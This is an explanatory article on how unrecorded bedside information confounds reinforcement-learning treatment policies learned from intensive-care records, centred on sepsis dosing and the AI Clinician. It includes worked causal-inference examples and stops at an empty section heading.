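# Unobserved confounding in reinforcement learning from medical records

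## Sepsis care, hospital records and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Researchers have used it to derive treatment rules from the records of past hospital patients, most often patients with sepsis. Doctors tended to treat the sickest of these patients earliest and most heavily, and the sickest patients also die most often, so an algorithm that learns from the records may wrongly attribute deaths to the treatment. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of intravenous fluids. Severely ill patients may receive fluids sooner than healthier patients and still do worse, which would lead a careless analysis to conclude that early fluids are harmful. An algorithm can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but not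 if the doctors acted on information that was not recorded.

### Sepsis and the dispute over dosing

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. In the international treatment guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the deadlier form, the circulation also fails. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels; norepinephrine is the usual first choice. Too little support leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can cause lasting harm.

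Doctors treating sepsis rely on a few measurements. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a whole heartbeat. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) set an initial target of 65 millimetres of mercury in septic shock. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes, so a high or rising level is a warning. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) measures organ dysfunction by giving each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 (best) to 24 (worst). The points for circulation depend partly on the dose of vasopressor, so the score reflects treatment as well as the patient's condition. Researchers updated SOFA only recently, after 30 years, as *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* explains, so the sepsis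 policies of the late 2010s relied on the old version.

Clinicians still disagree about how much fluid to give and when to add a vasopressor. The guidelines suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult, but the panel rated the evidence for this as low in certainty. For patients whose organs still lack blood flow afterwards, the panel suggested either a liberal or a restrictive approach, again with low certainty. The review *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* traces the dispute to a small single-hospital trial in which a protocol with large volumes of fluid appeared to cut mortality by 16 percentage points. Guidelines adopted the protocol, but three large trials in the United States, Australasia and the United Kingdom then failed to confirm the benefit, as did a pooled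 analysis of 3,723 patients.

ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large trial, randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to restricted fluids with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Over the first 24 hours, the two groups differed by about 1.1 litres of fluid. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). Peter Jones, who led the New Zealand arm, took the result to mean that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient (Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*).

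With so little to bind them, doctors treat sepsis differently. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, an observational study in 70 hospitals in 2018 and 2019, followed 591 patients with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. By 24 hours, the median patient had received 4.2 litres of fluid, and the middle half had received between 3.0 and 5.7 litres. Some of that spread comes from differences between the patients. A survey removes that explanation by asking everyone the same question. In *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis*, Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) asked US critical care clinicians about their usual practice; 47.5% reported starting vasopressors during the initial fluids and 51.9% after them. Only 4.9% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they hardly suggest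 a consensus.

An even result on average could equally mean that the choice hardly matters, or that some patients need fluid and others need vasopressors, so the gains and losses cancel out. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the view that patients respond very differently to the same treatment and that doctors do not all agree on any one treatment. If that is right, machine learning could find a rule that fits the dose to the patient and saves lives that a uniform protocol cannot. Disagreement among doctors also provides the data to learn from, because hospital records then contain similar patients who received different care.

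### What the records hold

The best-known public collection of intensive-care records is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds from the files of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers may use it once they have taken a course in protecting human subjects and signed a data agreement. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the third version, which covers 38,597 adults who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. It has vital signs at roughly hourly intervals, laboratory results, drugs, fluids in and out, billing codes and dates of death. An average hospital admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which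 runs from 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. Other collections include eICU, which has about 200,000 stays across 208 American hospitals.

These records are a by-product of care. Nobody designed them to explain why a doctor chose one dose over another, and some of what the doctor knew never reached the database. For instance, laboratories typically report interim results of a bacterial culture to the people treating the patient, but Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the microbiology table has only the final interpretation. A doctor who changed the treatment after hearing that bacteria were growing in the blood would appear in the data to have changed it for no reason. The free-text notes in MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries and radiology reports, so the progress notes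 doctors write during a stay are missing too, though MIMIC-III included them.

Doctors also base treatment on what they see at the bedside. The 2026 guidelines allow them to give vasopressors together with fluid, without waiting, when shock is unstable. Under the guidelines, they judge instability by physical examination, looking for signs such as mottled skin, an ashen look or confusion, alongside measurable signs such as a racing heart. Some of this may be recorded in a nurse's chart entry or a line of free text. But an algorithm learns only from the columns its designers extract, so a sign recorded only in an unextracted note is missing from its data.

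### Learning a policy from fixed data

Reinforcement learning models treatment as a series of decisions, made every few hours, for example. At each decision point, the algorithm receives the patient's *state*, a summary of the patient's condition that might include blood pressure, lactate, age and the fluids given so far. It chooses an *action*, such as a dose of fluid combined with a dose of vasopressor, and the patient moves to a new state. At one or more points, the algorithm also receives a *reward*, a number that scores the results, which in sepsis designers usually tie to survival. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a treatment, or to probabilities of treatments. A policy's *value* is the average total reward that patients would obtain under it, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest value.

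The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. The word "Markov" stands for a strong assumption, that the present state contains everything about the patient's past that bears on what happens next. Within this frame the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

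$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of giving treatment $a$ to a patient in state $s$ and treating as well as possible from then on. The equation splits that value into the immediate reward, $r(s,a)$, and the value of the patient's next state, averaged over the possible states $s'$ according to their probabilities $P$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

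In an invented example, the only reward comes at the end of the stay, 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and $\gamma$ is 1. The worth of a state or treatment is then the patient's chance of survival. Suppose a vasopressor takes 70% of patients in some state to a stable condition worth 0.9 and the other 30% to a worse one worth 0.4. The vasopressor is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If withholding it is worth 0.70, the policy gives the drug. An algorithm repeats this calculation over all states and treatments, carrying information about deaths and survivals backwards from the end of the stay, until the results stop changing.

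The algorithm uses records of past care to estimate $P$, the chance that a patient in state $s$ *would* reach state $s'$ if a doctor gave treatment $a$. The records only show how often patients who *did* get treatment $a$ went on to reach $s'$. This frequency matches $P$ only if, among patients with the same recorded state, the doctor's choice carried no further information about how the patient was going to fare.

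In most of its famous successes, reinforcement learning could test actions by trying them. A chess program can try a doubtful move, lose, and rate that move lower afterward. Nobody can let an algorithm withhold vasopressors from a patient in shock to see what happens, so in medicine it learns from a fixed set of old records. If a program wrongly concluded that vasopressors kill and could act on that conclusion, the resulting deaths would soon provide evidence against it. A program that learns only from records never gets that evidence. Its data describe patients whom other people treated, for reasons the records may not include.

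Evaluation of the learned policy has the same weakness, because any fact whose absence from the archive misled the learning is also missing from the evaluation. The archive shows how patients fared under the clinicians' policy, the pattern of treatment that doctors actually followed (also called the behaviour policy). Researchers use these data to estimate how patients would fare under the learned policy. Estimating the value of one policy from data produced under another is called off-policy evaluation. Raghu and colleagues used it when they reported, from the records of past patients, that their policy could lower hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points. The evidence for the better-known AI Clinician of 2018 was also of this kind.

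### Confounding by indication

Statisticians call a cause of both the treatment and the outcome a *confounder*. Hardly anyone doubts that patients with sepsis should get antibiotics quickly in the emergency department, but confounding can make early treatment look harmful. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management*, studied 9,180 patients with sepsis at four hospitals in Utah. Of those who received antimicrobial drugs within three hours of arrival, 9.5% died within 30 days, compared with 7.3% of those who waited longer. The patients treated early were sicker when they arrived: 10.4% were in shock, compared with 6.8% of the others, and 34.4% came by ambulance, compared with 22.8%. Doctors treated them sooner because they were sicker. Confounding that arises because sicker patients are given more treatment is called *confounding by indication*.

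Fluids show the same pattern. Smith and Perner (2012), in *Higher vs. lower fluid volume for septic shock*, split 164 patients from six Danish intensive care units by whether they had received more than four litres of fluid on the first day of shock. Median lactate was 3.4 millimoles per litre in the higher-volume group and 2.0 in the lower-volume group, but both groups had a median of 54 on SAPS II, a general severity score. An analyst who adjusted for that score alone would have judged the groups equally ill and attributed any difference in deaths to the fluid.

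Lactate and shock on arrival are both recorded, so an analyst can compare patients who match on them. Matching in this way can't correct for unobserved confounders, which are missing from the data used for learning. Interviews in the Utah study suggest that doctors' impressions of patients are one place to look for them. Peltan and colleagues questioned 18 of the emergency doctors, who described relying heavily on "gestalt", an overall impression of how ill someone looks. One claimed to have "a sense within 30 seconds of how sick someone is". The study also gives a rough idea of how much such impressions could affect treatment. After the researchers accounted for patients' recorded characteristics, the identity of the doctor explained only 5.1% of the variation in how long patients waited for antibiotics. The rest must come from other sources, such as a busy nurse, a slow pharmacy or the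 look of the patient. Busy nurses and slow pharmacies are useful to a learning algorithm because they vary treatment for reasons that have little to do with how ill the patient is. The look of the patient can confound the analysis because it is related to how ill the patient is. The 5.1% applies only to the timing of antibiotics, and the figure for fluids or vasopressors could be quite different.

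A bedside impression is a confounder only if it influences treatment and also reflects something that affects survival. The evidence that it influences treatment is fairly secure. In written cases that Munroe and colleagues sent to clinicians, 66.9% ordered more fluid when the examination suggested a "dry" patient and 26.5% when it suggested a "wet" one, with blood pressure and earlier fluids varied independently. It is harder to show that the impression reflects anything about the risk of death beyond what blood pressure, lactate and other measurements already indicate. Doctors' confidence in their own judgement does not show this, although it would be surprising if years of practice had not taught them to detect some of that additional risk.

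Adding more patients does not correct the error if the same variable is missing from every record. The error can make treatment look either better or worse than it is. For example, doctors sometimes withhold a drug from patients they believe cannot be saved. The untreated group then includes more people who would have died anyway, which makes the drug look more effective than it is.

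## The AI Clinician and the argument for its policy

In October 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a sepsis policy called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used hospital records to work out which combination of fluid and vasopressor would give each patient the best chance of being alive 90 days later. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, calls the AI Clinician the most prominent attempt to treat sepsis by learning from past patients.

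### How the team built the policy

The team developed the policy on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals in the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), the larger private collection behind the public eICU data. All the patients had a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. The team excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in eRI because their staff had recorded drug doses or fluids too rarely.

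They also removed patients whose doctors seemed to have stopped trying to save them. These patients had received vasopressors, came off them at the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. Without this step, the algorithm might have treated a decision to let someone die as a choice of dose. In effect, the team corrected for one unrecorded cause, the doctor's judgement that treatment was futile, by guessing it from the timing of the death.

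For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs already given. They grouped up to 72 hours of data into four-hour steps, averaging measurements such as heart rate within each step and summing quantities such as urine output. They replaced missing values by carrying the last one forward for a limited time, and in MIMIC-III they filled the remaining gaps from similar records.

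A clustering algorithm then sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. The policy makes no distinction between patients in the same group. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was no dose, and the other four were quarters of the range of doses that doctors had given.

The team estimated the transition probabilities $P$ by counting how often patients moved between states after each treatment. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among treatments doctors had used fairly often. The reward, given at the end of the stay, was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor γ was 0.99 per step, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one.

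The team then used *policy iteration* to find the best policy. The procedure starts from a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, then repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy.

The clusters depend on which patients are included and on a random starting point, so the team repeated the whole process 500 times, each time on a random 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions. They scored each resulting policy on the other 20% by weighted importance sampling, which reweights patients by how closely their care matches the policy. If the policy always took its recommended action, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. The team therefore assumed that the recommended action would be taken 99% of the time and spread the last 1% over the other actions, which gives such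 patients a small weight. They chose the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of its performance.

Public accounts made the training sound larger than it was. Imperial BRC (2018), the university's biomedical research centre, quoted the senior author, Aldo Faisal, as saying that the system had "the life time experience of 8 doctors". He explained that an intensive care doctor sees about 15,000 patients before retiring, while the system had learned from each of nearly 100,000. But most of those patients were used only to test the policy. Each candidate policy learned from about 13,700 admissions, fewer than the number of patients Faisal said one doctor sees in a career.

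### What the team found

In the eRI hospitals, the median estimated value of the AI policy was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. The middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7 for the AI and from 54.7 to 58.8 for the clinicians. In a less decisive check, the team held the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different clusterings. The AI's 95% lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound 66.4% of the time.

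These values can be converted roughly into death rates. After discounting over a full 72 hours, survival is worth about 84 points at the first decision and death about −84. In eRI, where the team had to use death in hospital because 90-day survival was not available, 16.4% of patients died. That gives 0.836 × 84 − 0.164 × 84, or about 56, which is close to the doctors' 56.9. By the same calculation, a value of 84.5 means that practically every patient survives. Shorter stays involve less discounting, so the value would allow for a few deaths, but not many. Better dosing of two drugs is very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, and Komorowski and colleagues did not predict that it would. They wrote that a reduction of "only a small percentage" would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The ranking of the two policies could still be right, but the gap between them is too large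 to be believable as a forecast.

On average, the AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Patients in eRI were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended dose, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the policy mostly recommended fairly low doses for more patients. Confounding by indication could explain why the policy recommended less fluid, but it would also predict less vasopressor, so it cannot fully explain the policy.

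The team's other main result came from comparing patients by how closely their doses matched the policy's advice. The vasopressor dose was very close to the advice 58% of the time and the fluid dose 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest in patients whose doses matched, and rose as doses moved further above or below the advice. Doctors decided who got the matching doses, so this was not a natural experiment. Averaging the gap over a stay also lets a dose above the advice cancel one below it.

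### The limits the team stated

Komorowski and colleagues listed several limitations, including the excluded hospitals, the different outcome in eRI and small differences in how they identified sepsis in the two databases. They also noted that the databases record laboratory results at the time of sampling, so the algorithm had access to some results before the doctors did. To check whether this mattered, they moved the results of slow tests, such as blood counts and kidney function, four hours later in the eRI data. The estimated value barely changed, at 85.1. This was only a partial test, because they had already trained the policy on MIMIC-III with the early values.

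The AI Clinician paper acknowledges, in its description of the method, that the data only partly represent a patient's true condition. Its list of limitations does not include the possibility that doctors acted on aspects of that condition missing from the data. It does call for prospective trials before anyone uses the system.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues were blunter the next year, when they replied to a critique by Jeter and colleagues. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they described the work as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. They conceded that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and that the first model could have learned some wrong decisions.

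The team then moved towards clinical use in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty do not see its advice. An ethics committee approved the plan in January 2022. A later registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, covers a study in which senior intensive care doctors evaluate the system.

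### Other policies from the same recipe

By March 2019, according to the team's reply, other researchers had posted well over a dozen preprints using its sepsis data. Researchers still use the combination of states, dose levels, survival rewards and off-policy evaluation. Some use neural networks, which can take in a patient's measurements directly, without sorting patients into clusters. *medR* (2026) trains such a "deep" policy on 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV and keeps the grid of 25 doses. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the 2018 data preparation but uses continuous doses. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) builds its policy on a large language model and still judges it by off-policy evaluation.

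Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) made the boldest claim, in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*. Their distributional method learns the whole spread of possible outcomes for each treatment, not just the average. They shortened the time steps to one hour and tested the policy in a simulator built from held-out MIMIC-III records. In 10,000 simulated stays, 88.76% of patients recovered under the policy and 85.41% under the doctors' usual treatment, judged by survival at 90 days. Judged by survival at 28 days, the policy did worse than the doctors, 87.08% against 89.57%. Even the favourable result is weak evidence about real patients, because patients in the simulator move between states as often as they did in the records. If unrecorded causes distorted those frequencies, the simulator reproduces the distortion as if it were an effect of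 the drugs.

Researchers have also applied the approach to corticosteroids, which doctors sometimes add in septic shock. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, learned a policy from 3,051 admissions in Amsterdam, using 24-hour steps. The policy withheld the drugs on 62% of patient-days, while doctors withheld them on 52%. The researchers had expected a bias toward withholding, because doctors had mostly given corticosteroids to the sickest patients. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, developed another policy on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU.

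Mechanical ventilation is a rare case where two policies for the same decision can be compared. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) closely followed the 2018 method and reported values of 83.3 and 84.1 for its policy, VentAI, in two databases, against 51.1 for clinicians. VentAI favoured smaller breaths than the doctors had used and avoided the lowest settings of PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from emptying fully. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that its policy would also beat the doctors, with hospital mortality of 12.1% against 14.3% in eICU, but that policy recommended larger breaths and lower PEEP.

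The two policies may conflict less than they appear to, because the doctors in VentAI's training data gave larger breaths to begin with (a mean of 8.3 millilitres per kilogram, against a median of 7.8 in the data Liu and colleagues used). Both policies could be moving breath size towards a similar middle value. But both scored well in off-policy evaluation, so a hospital can't use it to choose between them.

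### The argument in five premises

Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the AI policy's value was reliably higher than the doctors' and that its advice *could* improve outcomes. To get from their data to the claim that it *would* takes five premises:

1. The record holds every common cause of treatment and outcome.
2. The state summary and the order of events preserve that information.
3. Doctors gave the recommended treatments often enough to similar patients.
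4. The estimator returns the policy's value.
5. That value carries over to new patients and to doctors who use the advice.

**Conclusion:** because the estimated value is higher than that of the doctors' own treatment, adopting the policy would save lives.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows, subject to the statistical uncertainty in the estimate. If one fails, the policy might still be better than current care, but the 2018 results would no longer be a good reason to think so.

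Premise 1, that the record is complete, is the hardest to check from the data. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47% and the actual mortality was 22.5%, so their counts reproduce what happened when doctors chose the treatment. The counts would do that just as well if the doctors had relied on unrecorded signs, because the simulated doctors give the same treatments, in the same proportions, to patients who fare the same way. Unrecorded signs would cause errors only when the simulation followed a different policy.

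*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, came close to saying that such signs exist. It looked for decisions that seemed plainly dangerous, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had done this in 53.7% of the cases where mean arterial pressure was below 55 mmHg. The untreated patients tended to have low lactate and low SOFA scores, and the paper suggested that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. It accepted that context missing from the data might explain some of the apparently dangerous choices, though the researchers had selected the data to limit this. If doctors can tell at the bedside that a pressure of 50 is harmless in one patient and not in another, an algorithm without that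 information will misjudge the effect of treatment in both.

A complete record is not enough if the state summary discards part of it (premise 2). Sorting patients into 750 groups loses some differences between them, and a four-hour average cannot show whether blood pressure fell before a dose or rose after it. The 2018 team tested one consequence of the Markov assumption, that a patient's chance of leaving a state should not depend on how long the patient has been in it, and found a good fit. The test does not show whether patients within a state differ in ways that influenced their doctors. For the argument to hold, the record and the summary must together satisfy *sequential ignorability*, which means that, given the recorded history, each treatment choice is independent of the outcomes the patient would have under each treatment.

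Statisticians call premise 3 *overlap*. The team designed the policy with this in mind, and its reply offers some support for the premise. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time, but in the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The data are also thinner than the number of admissions suggests. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, and the training records would supply only about ten examples of each if they were spread evenly. They are spread unevenly, so some combinations have fewer.

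For premise 4, the team relied on weighted importance sampling being *consistent*, meaning that its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, provided that the earlier premises hold. With limited data, its estimates can be badly wrong, and there are three warning signs. First, a value of 84.5 implies almost no deaths. Second, the same estimator gave the zero-drug policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, a higher value than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Third, in the 2022 safety study, Festor and colleagues estimated the original AI policy at 99.5 and the doctors at 0. A value of 0 corresponds to as many deaths as survivals, yet about four in five patients in the 2018 extract from the same database were alive at 90 days.

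The eRI test supports premise 5, because the policy kept its high estimated value in 128 hospitals whose data were not used to train it. But the test cannot reveal an error that both datasets share. If doctors in Boston gave more fluid to patients who looked grey and confused, doctors elsewhere in the United States probably did too. In practice, doctors could also reject some of the policy's advice. A doctor who cuts fluids as advised but rejects the extra vasopressor is following a mixture of the AI's policy and the doctor's own, and the 2018 evaluation did not estimate the value of that mixture.

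## What unobserved confounding does to a sequence of decisions

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for the AI Clinician are that the record is complete and that the state summary preserves its information. Together they amount to sequential ignorability. This assumption concerns what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not get, so stating it exactly requires notation for those unobserved outcomes.

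### Potential outcomes and sequential ignorability

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the notation with a patient named Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant but would have lived without it. $Y$ is 1 for death and 0 for survival, so Zeus's two *potential outcomes* are $Y^{a=1}=1$ with the transplant and $Y^{a=0}=0$ without it. Because they differ, the transplant caused his death. In practice, nobody can know this about a single patient, since only one of the two outcomes happens, so researchers compare groups instead. The comparison is fair if the treated patients, had they gone without treatment, would have died at the same rate as the untreated patients did, and vice versa. Doctors rarely treat at random, so analysts can usually hope for this only among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

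In 1986, James Robins, a physician by training, extended the idea to sequences of treatments. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest in causation to workers' compensation cases, where he had to testify whether chemicals at work had probably caused an illness or death. Most biostatisticians of the time insisted that only randomised trials could show causation, but nobody could ethically run a trial that exposed workers to harmful chemicals.

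Richardson and Rotnitzky explain his approach with an HIV study that has two decisions. Doctors give or withhold antiretroviral drugs at a first visit ($A_1$) and again at a second ($A_2$). Just before the second visit they measure $L$, the patient's level of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Each patient has four potential outcomes, $Y(a_1,a_2)$, one for each combination of drug and no drug. Researchers can work out the average of each from the records if two conditions hold:

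$$Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_2 \mid A_1=a_1,\ L=l$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among patients with". At the first visit, patients who get the drug must have the same prospects as patients who do not. At the second, this must hold among patients with the same earlier treatment and CD4 level. A trial would satisfy both conditions if the investigators assigned the drug at random at each visit, even if they gave patients with low CD4 levels a better chance of getting it. An analyst who assumes sequential ignorability treats the doctors' decisions as if they had been randomized in this way.

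Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state the condition for any number of decisions. At every step, given the recorded history, the treatment must be independent of all the states and rewards that would follow under every possible sequence of treatments. They point out that most off-policy evaluation methods rely on this condition, often implicitly. They also consider it "almost always violated" when the data come from decision makers whose decision rule is unknown.

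### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but 500 are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill. The doctors can see the difference, and they give vasopressors to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the severe patients and from 10% to 8% in the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
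|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All, as the record shows them | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A learning algorithm has only the bottom row, where mortality is 33.6% with the drug and 18% without it, so the learned policy withholds the drug from everyone. The algorithm estimates that 180 of the 1,000 patients would die under this policy, compared with 258 under current care. In fact, 300 would die if nobody were treated (250 severe patients and 50 mild ones), and 240 would die if everybody were. The policy therefore appears to prevent 78 deaths but would actually cause 42 more than current care. Off-policy evaluation on the same records would not reveal the error, because it would count each of the 500 untreated patients twice to represent all 1,000 and would also estimate 180 deaths.

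The doctors in this example strongly prefer to treat severe patients, but a much weaker preference would also mislead the algorithm. With these death rates, the drug looks harmful as soon as doctors treat more than about 58% of the severe patients and fewer than 42% of the mild ones. A weak preference is enough because severe patients are five times as likely to die as mild patients with the same record. In real data, lactate, blood pressure and the other recorded variables probably capture much of that difference. The smaller the remaining difference, the stronger the doctors' preference has to be before the drug looks harmful.

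### Why no test on the record can verify the assumption

To check that treated and untreated patients are comparable, an analyst would need to know how often the untreated patients would have died if they had received the drug. No record contains this information, so Hernán and Robins call verification "logically impossible". Recording more variables can make the assumption of comparability more plausible, but patients may still differ in ways that weren't recorded. In Hernán and Robins's example, doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers, and the investigators don't know this. Collecting data on smoking would fix that problem, but the doctors might have other preferences that the investigators don't know about.

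A second hospital with 1,000 patients could have the same record as the first, even if its patients really are all alike, its doctors treat half of them at random, and the drug is harmful, raising mortality from 18% to 33.6%. Both records would show 168 deaths among 500 treated patients and 90 among 500 untreated ones. Any average, correlation or measure of model fit would be the same for both hospitals, however many patients they added. But if everyone were treated, 240 patients would die in the first hospital and 336 in the second.

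Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, proved a similar result for sequences of decisions. They constructed pairs of artificial worlds that produce identical records but in which a new policy has different values, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In one pair, decision makers choose a treatment 60% of the time under one hidden condition and 40% under the other. Over ten decisions, the policy's value in the two worlds differs by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Evidence for or against sequential ignorability therefore has to come from outside the record, such as from asking doctors what they act on or from a randomised trial.

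### Two decisions and treatment-confounder feedback

Doctors adjust vasopressors throughout a stay. The morning dose changes the patient's condition at noon, and that condition influences the noon dose and the risk of death. The noon condition is therefore both an effect of the morning dose and a confounder of the noon dose, which epidemiologists call *treatment-confounder feedback*. The review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives an example from HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once the CD4 count had fallen below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count that later decisions depended on.

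Feedback causes problems even when the record is complete. Suppose the record now includes severity, and doctors choose 500 of 1,000 patients at random to get a morning dose. By noon, 30% of the patients who got it are severe, compared with 60% of the others. The doctors then treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, as before, and the death rate for each combination of severity and noon treatment is unchanged. The morning dose lowers the death rate from 29.0% to 19.3%.

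An ordinary regression that adjusts for noon severity and noon treatment would show no benefit from the morning dose. The morning dose saves lives by keeping patients from becoming severe, but the regression compares only patients who were equally severe at noon. A severe patient who gets the drug at noon has a 40% chance of dying, with or without the morning dose. Leaving noon severity out of the regression would make the noon dose look harmful, because mortality is 32.5% among patients treated at noon and 16.8% among the rest.

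Adjusting for noon severity can also create a false effect, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains as collider bias. Suppose some patients have undetected weak immune systems. Patients who are severe at noon despite a morning dose are more likely to be among them than patients who are severe without one. The comparison is then between treated patients who are weaker on average and untreated patients who are stronger. A drug that raises blood pressure but has no effect on survival could therefore appear to increase deaths. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins proved the standard survival models of the early 1980s could find such false effects even without unmeasured confounding.

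Robins's solution, the *g-formula*, uses noon severity without holding it fixed:

$$P(\text{death under } a_1,a_2)=\sum_{l} P(\text{death}\mid a_1,l,a_2)\,P(l\mid a_1)$$

The g-formula weights the death rate at each level of noon severity $l$ by how common that level is after morning treatment $a_1$. With the drug at both times, mortality is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.08, or 17.6%. Without the drug, it is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 34%. *gfoRmula* describes software that applies the method to real data.

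The Bellman equation averages in the same way, weighting each possible next state by its probability after a treatment. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids this error of ordinary regression if the state contains what it should. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins reinvented Bellman's method in 1989 without knowing of it. He thought estimation was so difficult that the method would be of only theoretical interest for finding the best treatment from epidemiological data.

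The g-formula and the Bellman equation both require sequential ignorability. If doctors act on something unrecorded that predicts survival, the patients who received a given sequence of treatments don't represent the other patients, and neither method can recover the effect the sequence would have on the whole population.

### Persistent and memoryless causes

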